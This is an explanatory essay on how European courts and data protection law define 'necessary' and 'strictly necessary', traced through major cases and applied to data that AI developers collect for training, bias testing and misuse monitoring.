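# Legal necessity tests and the data collected for AI training, bias correction and safety monitoring

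## The European rules that require data collection to be necessary

Under European data protection law, companies, public bodies and other organisations may collect and use information about people if they have a legal ground, and nearly every ground covers only uses that are "necessary" for some purpose. Developers of artificial intelligence constantly face this requirement when they train models on text that people wrote, test models for discrimination using records of people's ethnicity or health, and log what users type to catch misuse.

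The right to data protection is not absolute. According to the preamble of the EU's main data protection law, lawmakers and judges must weigh it against other rights and consider it in relation to its "function in society". *Data protection's function in society* (Nolan, 2025) traces that phrase through the case law and concludes that judges use it mostly as rhetoric to justify limits on the right, and that it has little content of its own. In practice, the limits depend on narrower concepts, and necessity is one of the most important.

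### Four terms

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), which has applied in every member state since 2018, defines its terms in Article 4.

Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, whether or not it includes a name. Under recital 26, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, a person is identifiable if someone could single them out by means "reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, the time and the available technology. So a forum post signed with a nickname is personal data in a training set if a developer could, with reasonable effort, trace the nickname to its owner. If a developer replaces names with code numbers but keeps the key, the data are still personal data for that developer. Only anonymous information falls outside the law. Scholars have long complained about this breadth, and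 according to Nolan, Nadezhda Purtova coined the phrase "The Law of Everything" to describe it.

Article 9 calls sensitive data "special categories". The list covers data that reveal a person's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership, as well as genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. A recruitment firm handles sensitive data if it records applicants' ethnic origin to check whether its screening model rejects one group more often. Bank details and location histories are not on the list.

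Processing is any operation on personal data, including collecting, storing, consulting, combining and erasing it. A developer who downloads a million web pages and then deletes half of them has processed the personal data in all of them.

The controller is the person or body that decides why and how to process the data. If an AI developer hires a firm to scrape websites (copy their pages automatically) and tells it in writing which sites and kinds of data to collect, the developer will generally be the controller and the firm only a "processor" acting on its behalf. This example comes from *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national data protection authorities agree common positions. The EDPB took public comments on the draft until 30 October 2026. If the developer instead uses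 a dataset that somebody else has already scraped, each is in principle responsible for its own part. Two organisations that choose the collection criteria together are jointly responsible.

The GDPR also applies to a developer outside Europe that acts as a controller if it offers goods or services to people in the EU, even free of charge, or monitors people's behaviour there.

### Where the word "necessary" stands

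The oldest of these rules is in the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950, a treaty of the Council of Europe, which has 46 member states and is separate from the EU. Article 8 protects private and family life, home and correspondence. A public authority may interfere with these only if the interference is in accordance with the law and "necessary in a democratic society" for one of a closed list of aims. The Council of Europe's *Right to respect for private and family life* lists these aims as national security, public safety or the economic well-being of the country, the prevention of disorder or crime, the protection of health or morals, and the protection of other people's rights and freedoms.

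Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights does not mention data. The European Court of Human Rights built data protection into it case by case, beginning with *Leander v. Sweden* in 1987, the first time it examined a public authority's storage of personal data. The Court's registry keeps a guide to these cases (European Court of Human Rights, 2025), which does not bind the judges. The guide describes three tests: whether the interference was lawful, whether it pursued a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. The necessity test is fairly broad, since the guide places under it the duties to collect little data, keep them accurate, delete them in time, use them only for the original purpose and be open about how they are processed. The Convention binds states, so an AI company does not answer to it directly, although a state can breach Article 8 by failing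 to protect people's private life.

The next layer is the EU's own bill of rights, the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) publishes with the official explanations. The two most obvious articles contain no necessity test. The right in FRA's *Article 7* matches the Convention's almost word for word, with "communications" in place of "correspondence". FRA's *Article 8* makes data protection a separate right. Anyone who processes data must do so fairly, for specified purposes, and with the person's consent or "some other legitimate basis laid down by law", and an independent authority must control compliance.

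The word "necessary" appears in the Charter's general clause on limiting rights. Under FRA's *Article 52*, paragraph 1, a limitation must have a basis in law and respect the essence of the right. Subject to proportionality, it must also be "necessary and genuinely meet objectives of general interest" or serve the need to protect other people's rights. Under paragraph 3, Charter rights that correspond to Convention rights have the same meaning and scope, though EU law may protect people further. The official explanations list Article 7 of the Charter among the corresponding rights but not the separate right to data protection, which left the EU's judges room to develop that right in their own way.

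Companies deal day to day with the GDPR, whose Article 5 sets out principles for all processing. Under purpose limitation, controllers must collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not then use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. Under data minimisation, the data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purposes. Under storage limitation, controllers may keep data in identifiable form only as long as the purposes require. Nobody can judge whether a dataset is necessary without knowing its purpose.

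Article 6(1) adds that processing is lawful only if at least one of six grounds applies. The examples in the table show what a controller might invoke, but the ground may not hold in a real case.

| Ground in Article 6(1) | Must the processing be "necessary"? | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Consent | No | A chatbot user opts in to training on her conversations |
| (b) A contract with the person | Yes | The provider processes a user's question in order to answer it |
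| (c) A legal obligation of the controller | Yes | The provider keeps billing records that tax law demands |
| (d) Someone's vital interests | Yes | The provider gives an ambulance service the details of a user in mortal danger |
| (e) A public task or official authority | Yes | A public employment service runs a job-matching model under a statute |
| (f) Legitimate interests of the controller or a third party | Yes | A company scrapes public web pages to train a model |

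Even where processing is necessary, ground (f) does not apply if the interests or fundamental rights of the people concerned override the controller's interest, in particular where those people are children. Public authorities may not use it for their official tasks. A controller that relies on consent does not have to meet the necessity condition in Article 6, but Article 5 still limits it to the data that its purpose requires.

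Article 9(1) prohibits the processing of sensitive data, and Article 9(2) lists ten exceptions. Seven of them depend on necessity, including those for legal claims and, where EU or national law provides a basis, for substantial public interest and scientific research. The other three cover explicit consent, the internal work of non-profit bodies with a political, philosophical, religious or trade union aim, and data that the person has "manifestly made public". There is no general exception for legitimate interests, which causes much of the trouble for AI developers. According to the EDPB, a controller who handles sensitive data needs both an exception from Article 9 and a ground from Article 6.

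Police and prosecutors work under a separate law of the same date, the Law Enforcement Directive, which, unlike a regulation, takes effect through national legislation. Article 8 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016) permits processing that is "necessary" for a task of the competent authority. Article 10 permits the processing of sensitive data "only where strictly necessary", with safeguards, and only if the law authorises it, it protects someone's vital interests, or the person has manifestly made the data public. According to *Recital 94* of the EU's AI Act, police who use AI for biometric identification have to satisfy Article 10. The directive does not cover AI companies acting for their own purposes, but the distinction still matters to them because the courts came to treat strict necessity as a separate, tighter test and have not confined it to the police.

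### Who makes the assessment and who checks it

The controller must first justify its data collection. Article 5(2) of the GDPR makes it responsible for complying with the data protection principles and for being able to demonstrate compliance, so a controller that cannot explain why it needed the data will have difficulty meeting this duty.

Where processing is likely to create a high risk for people, the explanation has to take the form of a data protection impact assessment, which the controller must carry out before it starts. Article 35 names some cases where this is compulsory, including large-scale processing of sensitive data. The document must contain at least:

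- a description of the processing and its purposes, including any legitimate interest the controller relies on
- an assessment of the "necessity and proportionality" of the processing in relation to those purposes
- an assessment of the risks to the people concerned
- the safeguards and other measures that the controller plans against those risks

A controller must ask its data protection officer, if it has one, for advice, and must review the assessment at least when the risk changes. If a high risk would remain despite the planned measures, the controller must consult the national data protection authority before going ahead. If the authority thinks the plan would break the law, it has up to eight weeks, which it can extend by six, to advise in writing, and it can also use its enforcement powers.

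Most checking happens after a complaint or an investigation. The authority examines the controller's reasoning, and a company can challenge the outcome in a national court. If the judges are unsure what EU law means, they can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets the Charter, the GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive. The national court then applies that interpretation and decides the case.

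This division of labour can leave a national court unsure how to apply a CJEU judgment. One national court asked the CJEU about "strictly necessary" in the Law Enforcement Directive. After the judgment in case C-205/21, the national court still could not tell whether it was allowed to order the collection of a person's sensitive data, so it asked again. The Advocate General, an adviser to the CJEU, described the episode in the opinion in case C-80/23, which is available on the legal database BAILII.

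The European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR) in Strasbourg is separate from this chain. It interprets the Convention and hears complaints against states, normally from people who have already tried the national courts.

### Why consent rarely works at web scale

Consent is the only ground in Article 6(1) without a necessity condition, but a developer who relies on it must meet other demanding conditions. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The controller must be able to prove that people consented. They may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it.

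The EDPB thinks consent would "most probably not be an applicable legal basis" for data from the open web. A scraper has no relationship with the people whose words it copies and usually cannot identify them all or contact them beforehand. People do not consent to scraping by posting on a public page, and site operators do not consent by leaving out a robots.txt file, which tells crawlers to keep out. Withdrawn consent would also be hard to honour, since developers cannot easily remove one person's data from a trained model. For sensitive data, the International Association of Privacy Professionals regards explicit consent as not feasible for scraping in *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR*.

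Consent can still work in some cases. The EDPB gives the example of a closed group of 5,000 people whose names and email addresses the developer has, and expects the developer to inform each of them individually. A developer that can write to them can also ask for their consent. Consent can also work for paid volunteers and users who opt in. But volunteers may differ from the people a system is later used to assess, which matters when measuring bias, and people who intend to misuse a chatbot are unlikely to agree to monitoring.

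The remaining grounds all have a necessity condition, and private AI developers mostly rely on one of them, legitimate interest. They must show that they have a legitimate interest, that the processing is necessary and that the balance of interests favours them. Providers already use this ground, but its use for training has been legally contested, and EU lawmakers are considering whether to write this practice into the GDPR. The proposal, the Data Omnibus, would amend several data laws, and the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that a new article would expressly allow controllers to process personal data for developing and operating AI on the basis of legitimate interest. The article would refer back to Article 6(1)(f), so the necessity condition would presumably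 survive. The member states also want to keep the current definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

### Three datasets

The necessity tests look different depending on what a developer wants the data for, and three uses cover most of the disputed ground.

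Another example from the EDPB illustrates the training of general-purpose models. A developer collects a very large number of posts from social media pages and discussion forums, going back 20 years. The data include no direct identifiers, and the developer leaves out pages on which people are directly identifiable. The data may still cover thousands or millions of people, some of whom will have written about an illness or a vote.

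The recruitment firm in the earlier example might also hold 20,000 past job applications, with the decision on each, and want to find and correct bias. To compare rejection rates between groups, it adds a column with every applicant's ethnic origin. The dataset is much smaller than a web crawl, but the column needed for the comparison puts sensitive data in every row.

The third use is safety monitoring. A chatbot provider runs an automated filter over conversations and stores any that the filter flags as possible attempts to write malware or plan violence, along with the account identifier, the time and the full text. Users did not write these messages for publication. Many flagged messages will be innocent, and some may come from people who are frightened or ill.

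## How the courts came to separate strict from ordinary necessity

None of the European laws described so far defines "necessary". Judges defined it instead, often in cases unrelated to computers. The stricter meaning entered EU data protection law through one sentence in a 2008 case about Finnish tax records. The court did not explain that sentence, and judges have been working out what it means since.

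### Between "indispensable" and "useful"

In 1971 the London publisher Richard Handyside printed 20,000 copies of *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish guide for schoolchildren with a 26-page section on sex. Police seized about 1,200 copies. A magistrate convicted him under the obscenity laws, fined him £25 on each of two charges and ordered the seized books destroyed. Handyside lost his appeal and took the United Kingdom to the ECtHR, relying on Article 10 of the Convention, which protects freedom of expression. Like Article 8 on private life, Article 10 requires any restriction to be "necessary in a democratic society".

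In *Handyside* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights said that "necessary" did not mean "indispensable" but was less flexible than words such as "useful", "reasonable" or "desirable". The judges pointed out that the Convention uses "absolutely necessary" in its article on lethal force and "strictly necessary" in its rule on excluding the press from trials, so "necessary" alone had to be a milder standard than either.

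The Court assessed necessity by asking three questions instead of defining the term: whether the measure answers a "pressing social need", whether it is proportionate to its aim, and whether the authorities' reasons for it are relevant and sufficient. National authorities make the first assessment, with some leeway that the Court calls a margin of appreciation, and the judges in Strasbourg then review it.

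Because of that leeway, the Court found no violation. Handyside argued for a less intrusive alternative, saying that the police needed at most a few copies as evidence. The Court replied that the police had good reason to take the whole stock and keep it from children until the trial. It made no difference that a Scottish magistrate had acquitted a bookseller over the book, or that nobody had been prosecuted over it in Northern Ireland.

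Two years later, in *Klass v. Germany* (1978), the same court applied the stricter phrase to secret surveillance. It held that states may secretly watch their citizens only as far as "strictly necessary" to safeguard democratic institutions, and it upheld the German law. The phrase returns in *Rotaru v. Romania* (2000) and *Kennedy v. the United Kingdom* (2010), so Meškić and Samardžić (2017) overstate when they say, in *The Strict Necessity Test on Data Protection by the CJEU*, that the ECtHR "forgot about its own invention" until the CJEU took up the idea. But they are right that it is missing from leading judgments on stored data, such as *Leander* and the 2008 ruling on British police DNA records, *S. and Marper*.

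### Two judgments on one day

On 16 December 2008 the CJEU, then called the European Court of Justice, delivered two major judgments on data protection. Judge Egils Levits prepared both. One depended on what was "necessary", and the other contained the words "strictly necessary".

The first concerned Heinz Huber, an Austrian who had moved to Germany in 1996 to work as an insurance agent. Germany kept a central register of foreign nationals living there for more than three months. Huber's entry held his name, date of birth, nationality, marital status, passport details, past statements of where he lived, and a record of when he had entered and left the country. Germans appeared only in some 7,700 local registers, which held fewer details. Huber asked the authorities to delete his data, and they refused.

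The legal question was whether the register was "necessary" for a public task under the 1995 Data Protection Directive, the predecessor of the GDPR. In *Heinz Huber v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2008), the European Court of Justice held that "necessary" has one meaning throughout the EU, which no member state may adjust. It then tested each use of the register separately.

Germany could use the register to apply the law on residence, on two conditions. It could contain only the data needed for this task, and centralising them had to let the authorities apply the law "more effectively" than scattered local files would. Only authorities with powers over residence could have access, and the office in charge had to keep the entries current and remove irrelevant ones. The German court had to check whether the register met the two conditions.

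EU law allowed Germany to count the foreigners moving in and out, and even presupposed that it would. But the count required only anonymous information, so storing individual records for statistics could not be necessary "on any basis". The police use of the register fell outside the directive, and the Court treated it as discrimination. Fighting crime means pursuing offenders of every nationality, so it could not justify systematic records of foreigners alone.

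*Huber* shows that ordinary necessity was already a real test. The summary *Huber v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* quotes Advocate General Poiares Maduro, who thought the authority must show that its measure is "the least restrictive" way to achieve its aim. The judges were somewhat more lenient, because a central register could pass if it worked better than the less intrusive local ones. Under the judges' test, a less intrusive alternative rules out a measure only if it works as well.

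The other case, usually called *Satakunnan* or *Satamedia*, came from Finland, where tax data are public. Satakunnan Markkinapörssi collected the data from tax offices and printed the names and incomes of about 1.2 million people in a newspaper, sorted by municipality and income bracket. Its sister company, Satamedia, let anyone text in a name and a town and receive that person's income for about €2. After complaints, the Finnish data protection ombudsman tried to stop both businesses, and the companies replied that this was journalism.

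The directive required member states to exempt journalism from parts of data protection law, but only where "necessary" to reconcile privacy with free expression. In *Veropörssi* (2008), named after the newspaper involved, the European Court of Justice read "journalism" broadly to cover anyone who disclosed information to the public by any medium, even for profit. To balance this broad reading, the court added that exemptions from data protection "must apply only in so far as is strictly necessary".

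The judges cited no authority for adding the word "strictly" and did not explain what it required. The word does not appear in the formal ruling, which left the Finnish courts to decide whether the companies' sole object was to inform the public. The Finnish Supreme Administrative Court later held that publishing the entire database was not journalism.

### Farm subsidies and the alternatives nobody examined

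The sentence next appeared in a dispute over publishing the names of people who received farm subsidies. EU rules required every member state to run a searchable website listing everyone who received money from the EU's farm funds, with their name, municipality, postcode where available, and the exact amount. A farming partnership, Volker und Markus Schecke, and a full-time farmer, Hartmut Eifert, wanted the German state of Hesse to keep them off the site. The applicants put the subsidies at 30% to 70% of recipients' total income, so neighbours could get a good idea of a recipient's earnings from the website. They argued that anonymous statistics would be enough to inform the public.

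In *Schecke* (2010) the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that transparency about public money is a legitimate aim and that publishing names serves it. It then quoted the "strictly necessary" sentence from the Finnish case and asked what alternatives the EU institutions had considered before choosing to publish everything. They had apparently considered none. They could have named only people who received more than a certain amount, or who received aid often or over long periods, and added general information on the remaining recipients. Several governments objected that a threshold would mislead taxpayers into thinking only big farms received money. The judges doubted this and said the institutions should have examined the question beforehand in any case. The Court struck down the rules for individuals and upheld them for companies. EU lawmakers brought back publication by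 name in 2013, with an exemption for recipients of small sums.

Lind and Strand (2011), in *A New Proportionality Test for Fundamental Rights?*, were surprised by how the Court came to apply strict necessity to EU legislation. In the Finnish case, "strictly necessary" had governed a national exemption and helped to reconcile two fundamental rights. In *Schecke* the Court applied the phrase when reviewing the EU's own legislation, where one right stood against a public interest. The Court had traditionally upheld EU measures unless they were "manifestly inappropriate", and the challenger had the difficult task of proving that an equally effective alternative existed. After *Schecke* the burden seemed to lie with the legislator. Lind and Strand identified the change early, but they disliked the result because they thought the Court gave transparency too little weight.

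### Phone records

A few years later the CJEU applied the test to strike down an entire EU law, the Data Retention Directive. The EU had adopted it quickly after the bombings in Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005. The directive required telephone and internet companies to keep records of every customer's communications for between six and 24 months, even if the customer was not under suspicion. The records showed who had contacted whom, when, for how long and from where, but not what they had said. The police could use them to fight terrorism and other serious crime. Challenges to the directive reached the CJEU from Ireland and Austria.

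In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union applied the Charter's limitation clause to the Data Retention Directive step by step. The directive left the essence of the right to privacy intact, since companies did not keep the content of communications. Fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim, and the records were a valuable tool for investigators, but the directive failed on necessity. Together, the records reveal a person's daily habits, movements and social circle, and the directive covered "practically the entire European population". Because the interference was so serious, the judges said, EU lawmakers had less discretion than usual and the Court's review had to be strict.

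They then looked for limits and found few. 5RB's *Court rules Directive to be a serious and disproportionate interference*, a note from a London barristers' chambers, lists what was missing:

- any distinction between people or means of communication, so that the directive covered everyone in the same way
- objective criteria for when the authorities could see the data and what they could use them for
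- firm criteria for how long companies had to keep the data
- sufficient protection against abuse and unlawful access
- a guarantee that companies would irreversibly destroy the data at the end of the period
- a duty to keep the data inside the EU

The Court declared the directive invalid. It did not say whether blanket retention was unlawful in itself or only in combination with the other defects, and several governments concluded that their national laws could stay in force.

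The day after the judgment, the Swedish operator Tele2 told the country's telecoms regulator that it would stop retaining data (Jurius, 2017, *No General Obligation for Data Retention*). The regulator ordered it to resume, and the company sued. In the United Kingdom, Parliament had hurriedly passed a replacement law in 2014, and three individuals, including the politician Tom Watson, challenged it. The EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg heard the two cases together.

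In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson and Others* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU law rules out a general and indiscriminate duty to retain everyone's traffic and location data, even to fight serious crime. A state may order targeted retention as a precaution if it limits the kinds of data, the means of communication, the people and the period to what is strictly necessary. It needs objective evidence linking the people whose data it keeps to serious crime. As a rule, the police may then see only the data of people suspected of involvement in such crime, and only after a court or an independent body has approved the request. In later retention cases, the Court developed this into a scale on which graver threats permit more intrusive measures.

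### The ECtHR adopts the test, then loosens it

In January 2016, some months before *Tele2*, the ECtHR returned to its own wording on strict necessity and made it more precise. The applicants in *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* worked for an organisation that often criticised the government. For national security purposes, a Hungarian anti-terrorism unit could secretly search homes, open post and record electronic communications with only the justice minister's permission and no involvement by a judge. The law was broad enough to cover almost anyone.

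Citing *Digital Rights Ireland*, the Court held that in this field "necessary in a democratic society" means strictly necessary. Under the test, which Meškić and Samardžić quote, surveillance must be strictly necessary, as a general consideration, to safeguard democratic institutions and, as a particular consideration, for "the obtaining of vital intelligence in an individual operation". So a state has to justify both the power and each use of it. Hungary's law required the authorities to give some reason for a request but did not make them show strict necessity with evidence about the person they wanted to watch. The Court found a violation of Article 8.

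In *Breyer v. Germany* (2020), however, the ECtHR upheld a measure that covered nearly everyone. Germany required phone companies to record the name, address and date of birth of every customer, including people who bought prepaid SIM cards, and to keep these details until the end of the calendar year after the one in which the contract ended. Two brothers, Patrick and Jonas Breyer, complained that they could no longer use a phone anonymously.

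The Court applied the ordinary *Handyside* test, asking whether the interference met a pressing social need and was proportionate. It considered the interference real but fairly limited because the data, unlike those in *Digital Rights Ireland* and *Tele2*, did not show whom people called or where they went. European states disagreed on whether to require SIM card registration, which gave Germany some leeway. Criminals could evade the rule by using false names or somebody else's card, but registration still made investigations faster and simpler. One of the seven judges, Georgios Ranzoni, dissented.

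*Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021) is harder to explain by the harmlessness of the data, because it concerned the content of communications. After the disclosures of Edward Snowden, an American intelligence contractor, campaigners and journalists complained about a British programme that intercepted international communications in bulk, searched them with selection terms and passed some of them to analysts. The Court's Grand Chamber, its most senior formation, still held that states may in principle decide to intercept in bulk, with wide discretion over whether to do so but much less over how.

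The Grand Chamber required "end-to-end safeguards" instead of applying *Szabó*'s test to each operation. An independent body must authorise the interception at the outset, the agency must assess necessity and proportionality at every stage, and others must supervise the interception and review it afterwards. The British system failed on three points. A government minister had authorised the warrants, the applications did not describe the categories of search terms, and nobody gave prior internal approval for terms linked to a particular person. The Court therefore ruled against the United Kingdom over the design of its programme, but did not prohibit bulk interception. Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque wrote separately that the ruling had opened the gates to an electronic "Big Brother" in Europe.

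### The UK Supreme Court and "reasonably necessary"

The third departure came from a national court and is closer to the everyday work of a controller. Mr Irvine wanted to know whether South Lanarkshire Council, a local authority in Scotland, paid its workers equally. He used freedom of information law to ask how many employees in certain jobs stood at each point on the pay scale, without asking for names. The council refused, saying that this would breach data protection law and that his interest in the figures did not make disclosure "necessary" in the strict sense.

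Lady Hale, giving the judgment of the Supreme Court in *South Lanarkshire Council v Scottish Information Commissioner* (2013), rejected the strict reading. In EU law, she wrote, "necessary" means "'reasonably' rather than absolutely or strictly necessary", at least "in the context of justification rather than derogation". She still accepted Advocate General Maduro's statement in *Huber*, and added that in ordinary language a measure is not necessary if something less would achieve the aim. Mr Irvine's request met the test because he needed the figures for his legitimate interest and had asked for no more than that. Lady Hale also doubted that disclosing the figures interfered with anyone's private life, since nobody could identify the employees from them.

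Her contrast between justification and derogation is the best short account of the early cases. Mr Irvine relied on legitimate interest and the German authorities in *Huber* on the public task, both of which are regular legal grounds. Such grounds are part of the law's protection, and here "necessary" has its ordinary sense. The Finnish companies wanted an exemption from that protection, and exemptions must be narrow. The account also fits *Schecke* and *Digital Rights Ireland* fairly well, since in both the legislator was interfering with a Charter right.

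### What the strict test demands

The cases differ in four ways that an assessor can use, and the first is how closely the court examines the measure. Under the ordinary test, the authority that chose the measure has leeway, as the British courts had in *Handyside* and the German legislator had in *Breyer*. Under the strict test, the judges go through the measure clause by clause, and the *Digital Rights Ireland* judgment lists provisions that the measure lacked.

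Strict necessity also requires a more exact purpose. In *Breyer* the authorities could ask for subscriber details to prosecute crimes and minor regulatory offences, avert dangers and carry out intelligence work, and the ECtHR accepted this wide range. In *Digital Rights Ireland* the aim of fighting "serious crime" was legitimate, but the directive let each member state define which crimes were serious, and the Court counted this against the directive. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had gone further in 2010, when it struck down the German law implementing the directive. According to Meškić and Samardžić, it told lawmakers to list the crimes and required concrete facts to support a suspicion.

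The strict and ordinary tests differ most in how they treat less intrusive alternatives. Under the ordinary test in *Huber*, a more intrusive system passes if it works better than a milder one. In *Schecke*, which applied the strict test, the Court asked only whether milder measures would "still contribute effectively" to the aim. Meškić and Samardžić point out that under this wording an alternative no longer has to be as effective as the original, which makes the most effective option much harder to defend. The legislator now has to show that no milder measure would work well enough, and has to have looked into the alternatives beforehand.

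The role of safeguards also changed. In *Huber*, the limits on access and the duty to update entries followed from the purpose of the register. In *Digital Rights Ireland* and *Tele2*, rules on access, deletion and security were part of the necessity test, so a measure without them failed however useful the data were. This change is less closely linked to the word "strictly". In *Big Brother Watch*, the court required some of the most elaborate safeguards in this line of cases without applying *Szabó*'s two-part test, which suggests that the safeguards required depend on how serious the interference is, whatever the court calls its test.

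### The objection that the two tests are not really two

Some scholars doubt that strict necessity is a test of necessity at all. They object partly to the courts' careless language, which is common. The judges in *Huber* wrote "necessary", but the headline of the European Court of Justice's press release, *A centralised register of foreign nationals may contain only those data* (2008), continues "which are strictly necessary". In *Handyside*, a few paragraphs after distinguishing "necessary" from "strictly necessary", the ECtHR approved of the British authorities limiting themselves to "what was strictly necessary". By 2013 the CJEU was treating its strict formula as settled law in a dispute about private detectives who investigated estate agents.

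The more serious complaint is about method. On the usual view, a court reviewing a measure asks whether its aim is legitimate, whether the measure helps to achieve it, whether a milder measure would do, and whether the harm is out of proportion to the benefit. Meškić and Samardžić argue that in *Digital Rights Ireland* and *Tele2* the CJEU skipped the question of milder measures and put everything else under strict necessity: the vagueness of the purpose, the number of people affected, the length of storage, and the missing safeguards. If so, the supposedly stricter necessity test was mostly balancing. It was also hard to apply, since it was unclear whether one defect was enough to invalidate a law or whether all of them were required.

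The Court had an obvious alternative called "quick freeze", in which a phone company keeps data only about particular suspects, from the moment a court or other authority orders it to. An international treaty on cybercrime already provided for this. The Court's Advocate General had discussed it but rejected it because it does not build up a store of past data, and the German Constitutional Court had rejected it for much the same reason. Meškić and Samardžić argue that both had confused the means with the end, since the purpose was to fight serious crime and retention was only a way of doing it.

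They cite a German study of 2005 investigations, in which the data that the authorities wanted had already been deleted in only 0.01% of cases, and suggest that quick freeze would have worked in 99%. This stretches the figure, because the percentage refers to all criminal investigations, and in many of them the police presumably had no use for phone data. The two scholars also concede that investigators may not bother to ask for data that they expect to be gone. The study does not show that quick freeze was good enough, but a court serious about necessity would have answered the question it raises.

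Groussot and Petursson (2024), in *Public Security and Public Order in EU Law*, describe the same pattern more calmly. When a member state restricts the free movement of goods, people or capital on security grounds, the CJEU still generally asks whether the measure is suitable and whether a less restrictive one would do. In digital cases since *Digital Rights Ireland*, it instead asks whether the measure is "strictly necessary" and then balances public against private interests. They regard this as a new two-step framework and note that it differs from the wording of the Charter.

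The reply to the sceptics is that the results differ, whatever the judges call their steps. Germany's SIM card register and Sweden's retention law both covered practically every phone user, suspected or not. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the register, while the EU Court of Justice ruled against the retention law. The comparison has a weakness as evidence for two tests, because the data differed as much as the standards did. A list of subscribers reveals far less about people than a log of their calls and movements, so a single test that considered how serious the intrusion was might have produced the same two results.

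*Schecke* offers a cleaner comparison, because the purpose, the website and the judges were the same for everybody on the list. For individuals, the Court invoked strict necessity and struck the rules down, since the institutions had not examined narrower forms of publication. For companies, it did not invoke strict necessity. It said that the breach weighed differently, and for this milder intrusion it accepted as reason enough that checking whether each company's name identified a real person would put an "unreasonable administrative burden" on the authorities. So the outcome seems to depend largely on how serious the intrusion is, and "strict necessity" is largely the name for what courts demand once an intrusion is serious. Those demands still matter, because the requirement to examine alternatives can reverse an outcome.

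*Rīgas satiksme* (2017) shows that the words "strictly necessary" do not reliably indicate which test a court is applying. A taxi passenger in Riga opened a door into a passing trolleybus, and the transport company wanted to sue. The police gave it the passenger's name but withheld the address and identity number. The company relied on legitimate interest, the same regular ground as in *South Lanarkshire*, where Lady Hale had ruled out the strict reading. The CJEU still said that limits on data protection must be "strictly necessary". In a few lines, it then found that a name alone did not identify the passenger precisely enough to sue, so the further details were necessary. It did not consider other ways of recovering the money or require any of the safeguards that had decided the phone records cases.

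## Deciding which test a dataset must pass

Since the phrase "strictly necessary" is an unreliable guide, an assessor has to choose the test from the circumstances of the collection. Five questions bring them out:

1. Who collects the data: a company, a public body or the police?
2. What kind of data are they, and could someone infer anything sensitive from them?
3. For which purpose does the controller want them?
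4. On which legal ground does the controller rely?
5. Does a law command the collection, or only permit it?

The ordinary necessity test usually applies. Strict necessity applies where the governing provision requires it, as the Law Enforcement Directive does for sensitive data. Courts also tend to apply it when a measure intrudes as deeply as the phone records laws did. It is less clear which test the GDPR requires for sensitive data, which many AI datasets contain.

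### One ministry under two laws

The same authority can fall under different laws depending on why it collects data, so knowing who collected a dataset is not enough to decide which test it must pass. The CJEU's *Ministerstvo na vatreshnite raboti* (2023, case C-205/21) dealt with this problem at Bulgaria's interior ministry. The Law Enforcement Directive applies when the ministry takes fingerprints to investigate crime, but the GDPR applies when it takes its employees' fingerprints to control access to its offices. The judges warned that processing that is lawful under the directive is not necessarily lawful under the GDPR.

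The directive covers a private firm only if national law gives it public powers to fight crime. A chatbot provider that looks for criminal plans on its own initiative has no such powers and stays under the GDPR. It may still report a possible crime to the authorities in an individual case, unless it is bound to secrecy, because recital 50 of the GDPR treats such a report as a legitimate interest of the controller.

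If the purpose changes, the assessor has to go through the questions again. For example, if the provider stored conversations to catch abuse and now wants to train a model on them, it must check whether training is compatible with the original purpose, unless users consent or a law provides for the new use. In that check, the provider must consider the link between the two purposes, what users could expect, how sensitive the data are, the consequences for users and the safeguards.

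### Police records of faces, fingerprints and DNA

In the Bulgarian case, the authorities accused a woman, called V.S. in the judgments, of joining three other people in a scheme to evade VAT through two companies. After the accusation, made in 2021, the police asked for her photograph, fingerprints and a DNA sample. Bulgarian law required them to collect these from anyone accused of an intentional offence that the state prosecutes, a category that includes most offences in the criminal code. V.S. refused, and the police asked a court to let them use force. They sent the court little more than the accusation and the form on which she had refused.

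The CJEU started from the words "only where strictly necessary" in Article 10 of the directive. The European Commission's 2012 draft did not contain that phrase, so the lawmakers evidently added it on purpose. The French government objected that the French text requires "absolute" necessity while other versions require "strict" necessity. The Court replied that the standard is the same in every language.

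It then took the ordinary test, under which a less intrusive alternative counts only if it works as well, and added several demands:

- The purpose must be specific enough for someone to test the collection against it.
- The controller must satisfy itself that data outside the sensitive categories would not do.
- The purpose must be important enough, for example because the suspected crime is serious.
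- The check on data minimisation must be particularly strict.

The Bulgarian rule failed because it led to the collection of data from most accused people, whatever they had allegedly done. An accusation alone does not make it strictly necessary to collect someone's DNA. If the police already have enough evidence to accuse a person, the sample may add nothing to that investigation. Whether they need it for other investigations depends on the gravity and circumstances of the alleged offence, its links to other proceedings, and the person's record. The Court also asked whether ordinary identity details would be enough.

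The Bulgarian judges then offered to obtain the whole case file and assess strict necessity themselves. In *Ministerstvo na vatreshnite raboti* (2024), case C-80/23, the CJEU held that this would not cure the defect, because the assessment is the police's job. A court cannot make up for the police having no duty to assess necessity, because judges see only the cases of people who refuse to give samples. The ruling concerns the directive, but a company that skipped its own assessment and hopes a regulator will supply one later has much the same problem under the GDPR's accountability rule.

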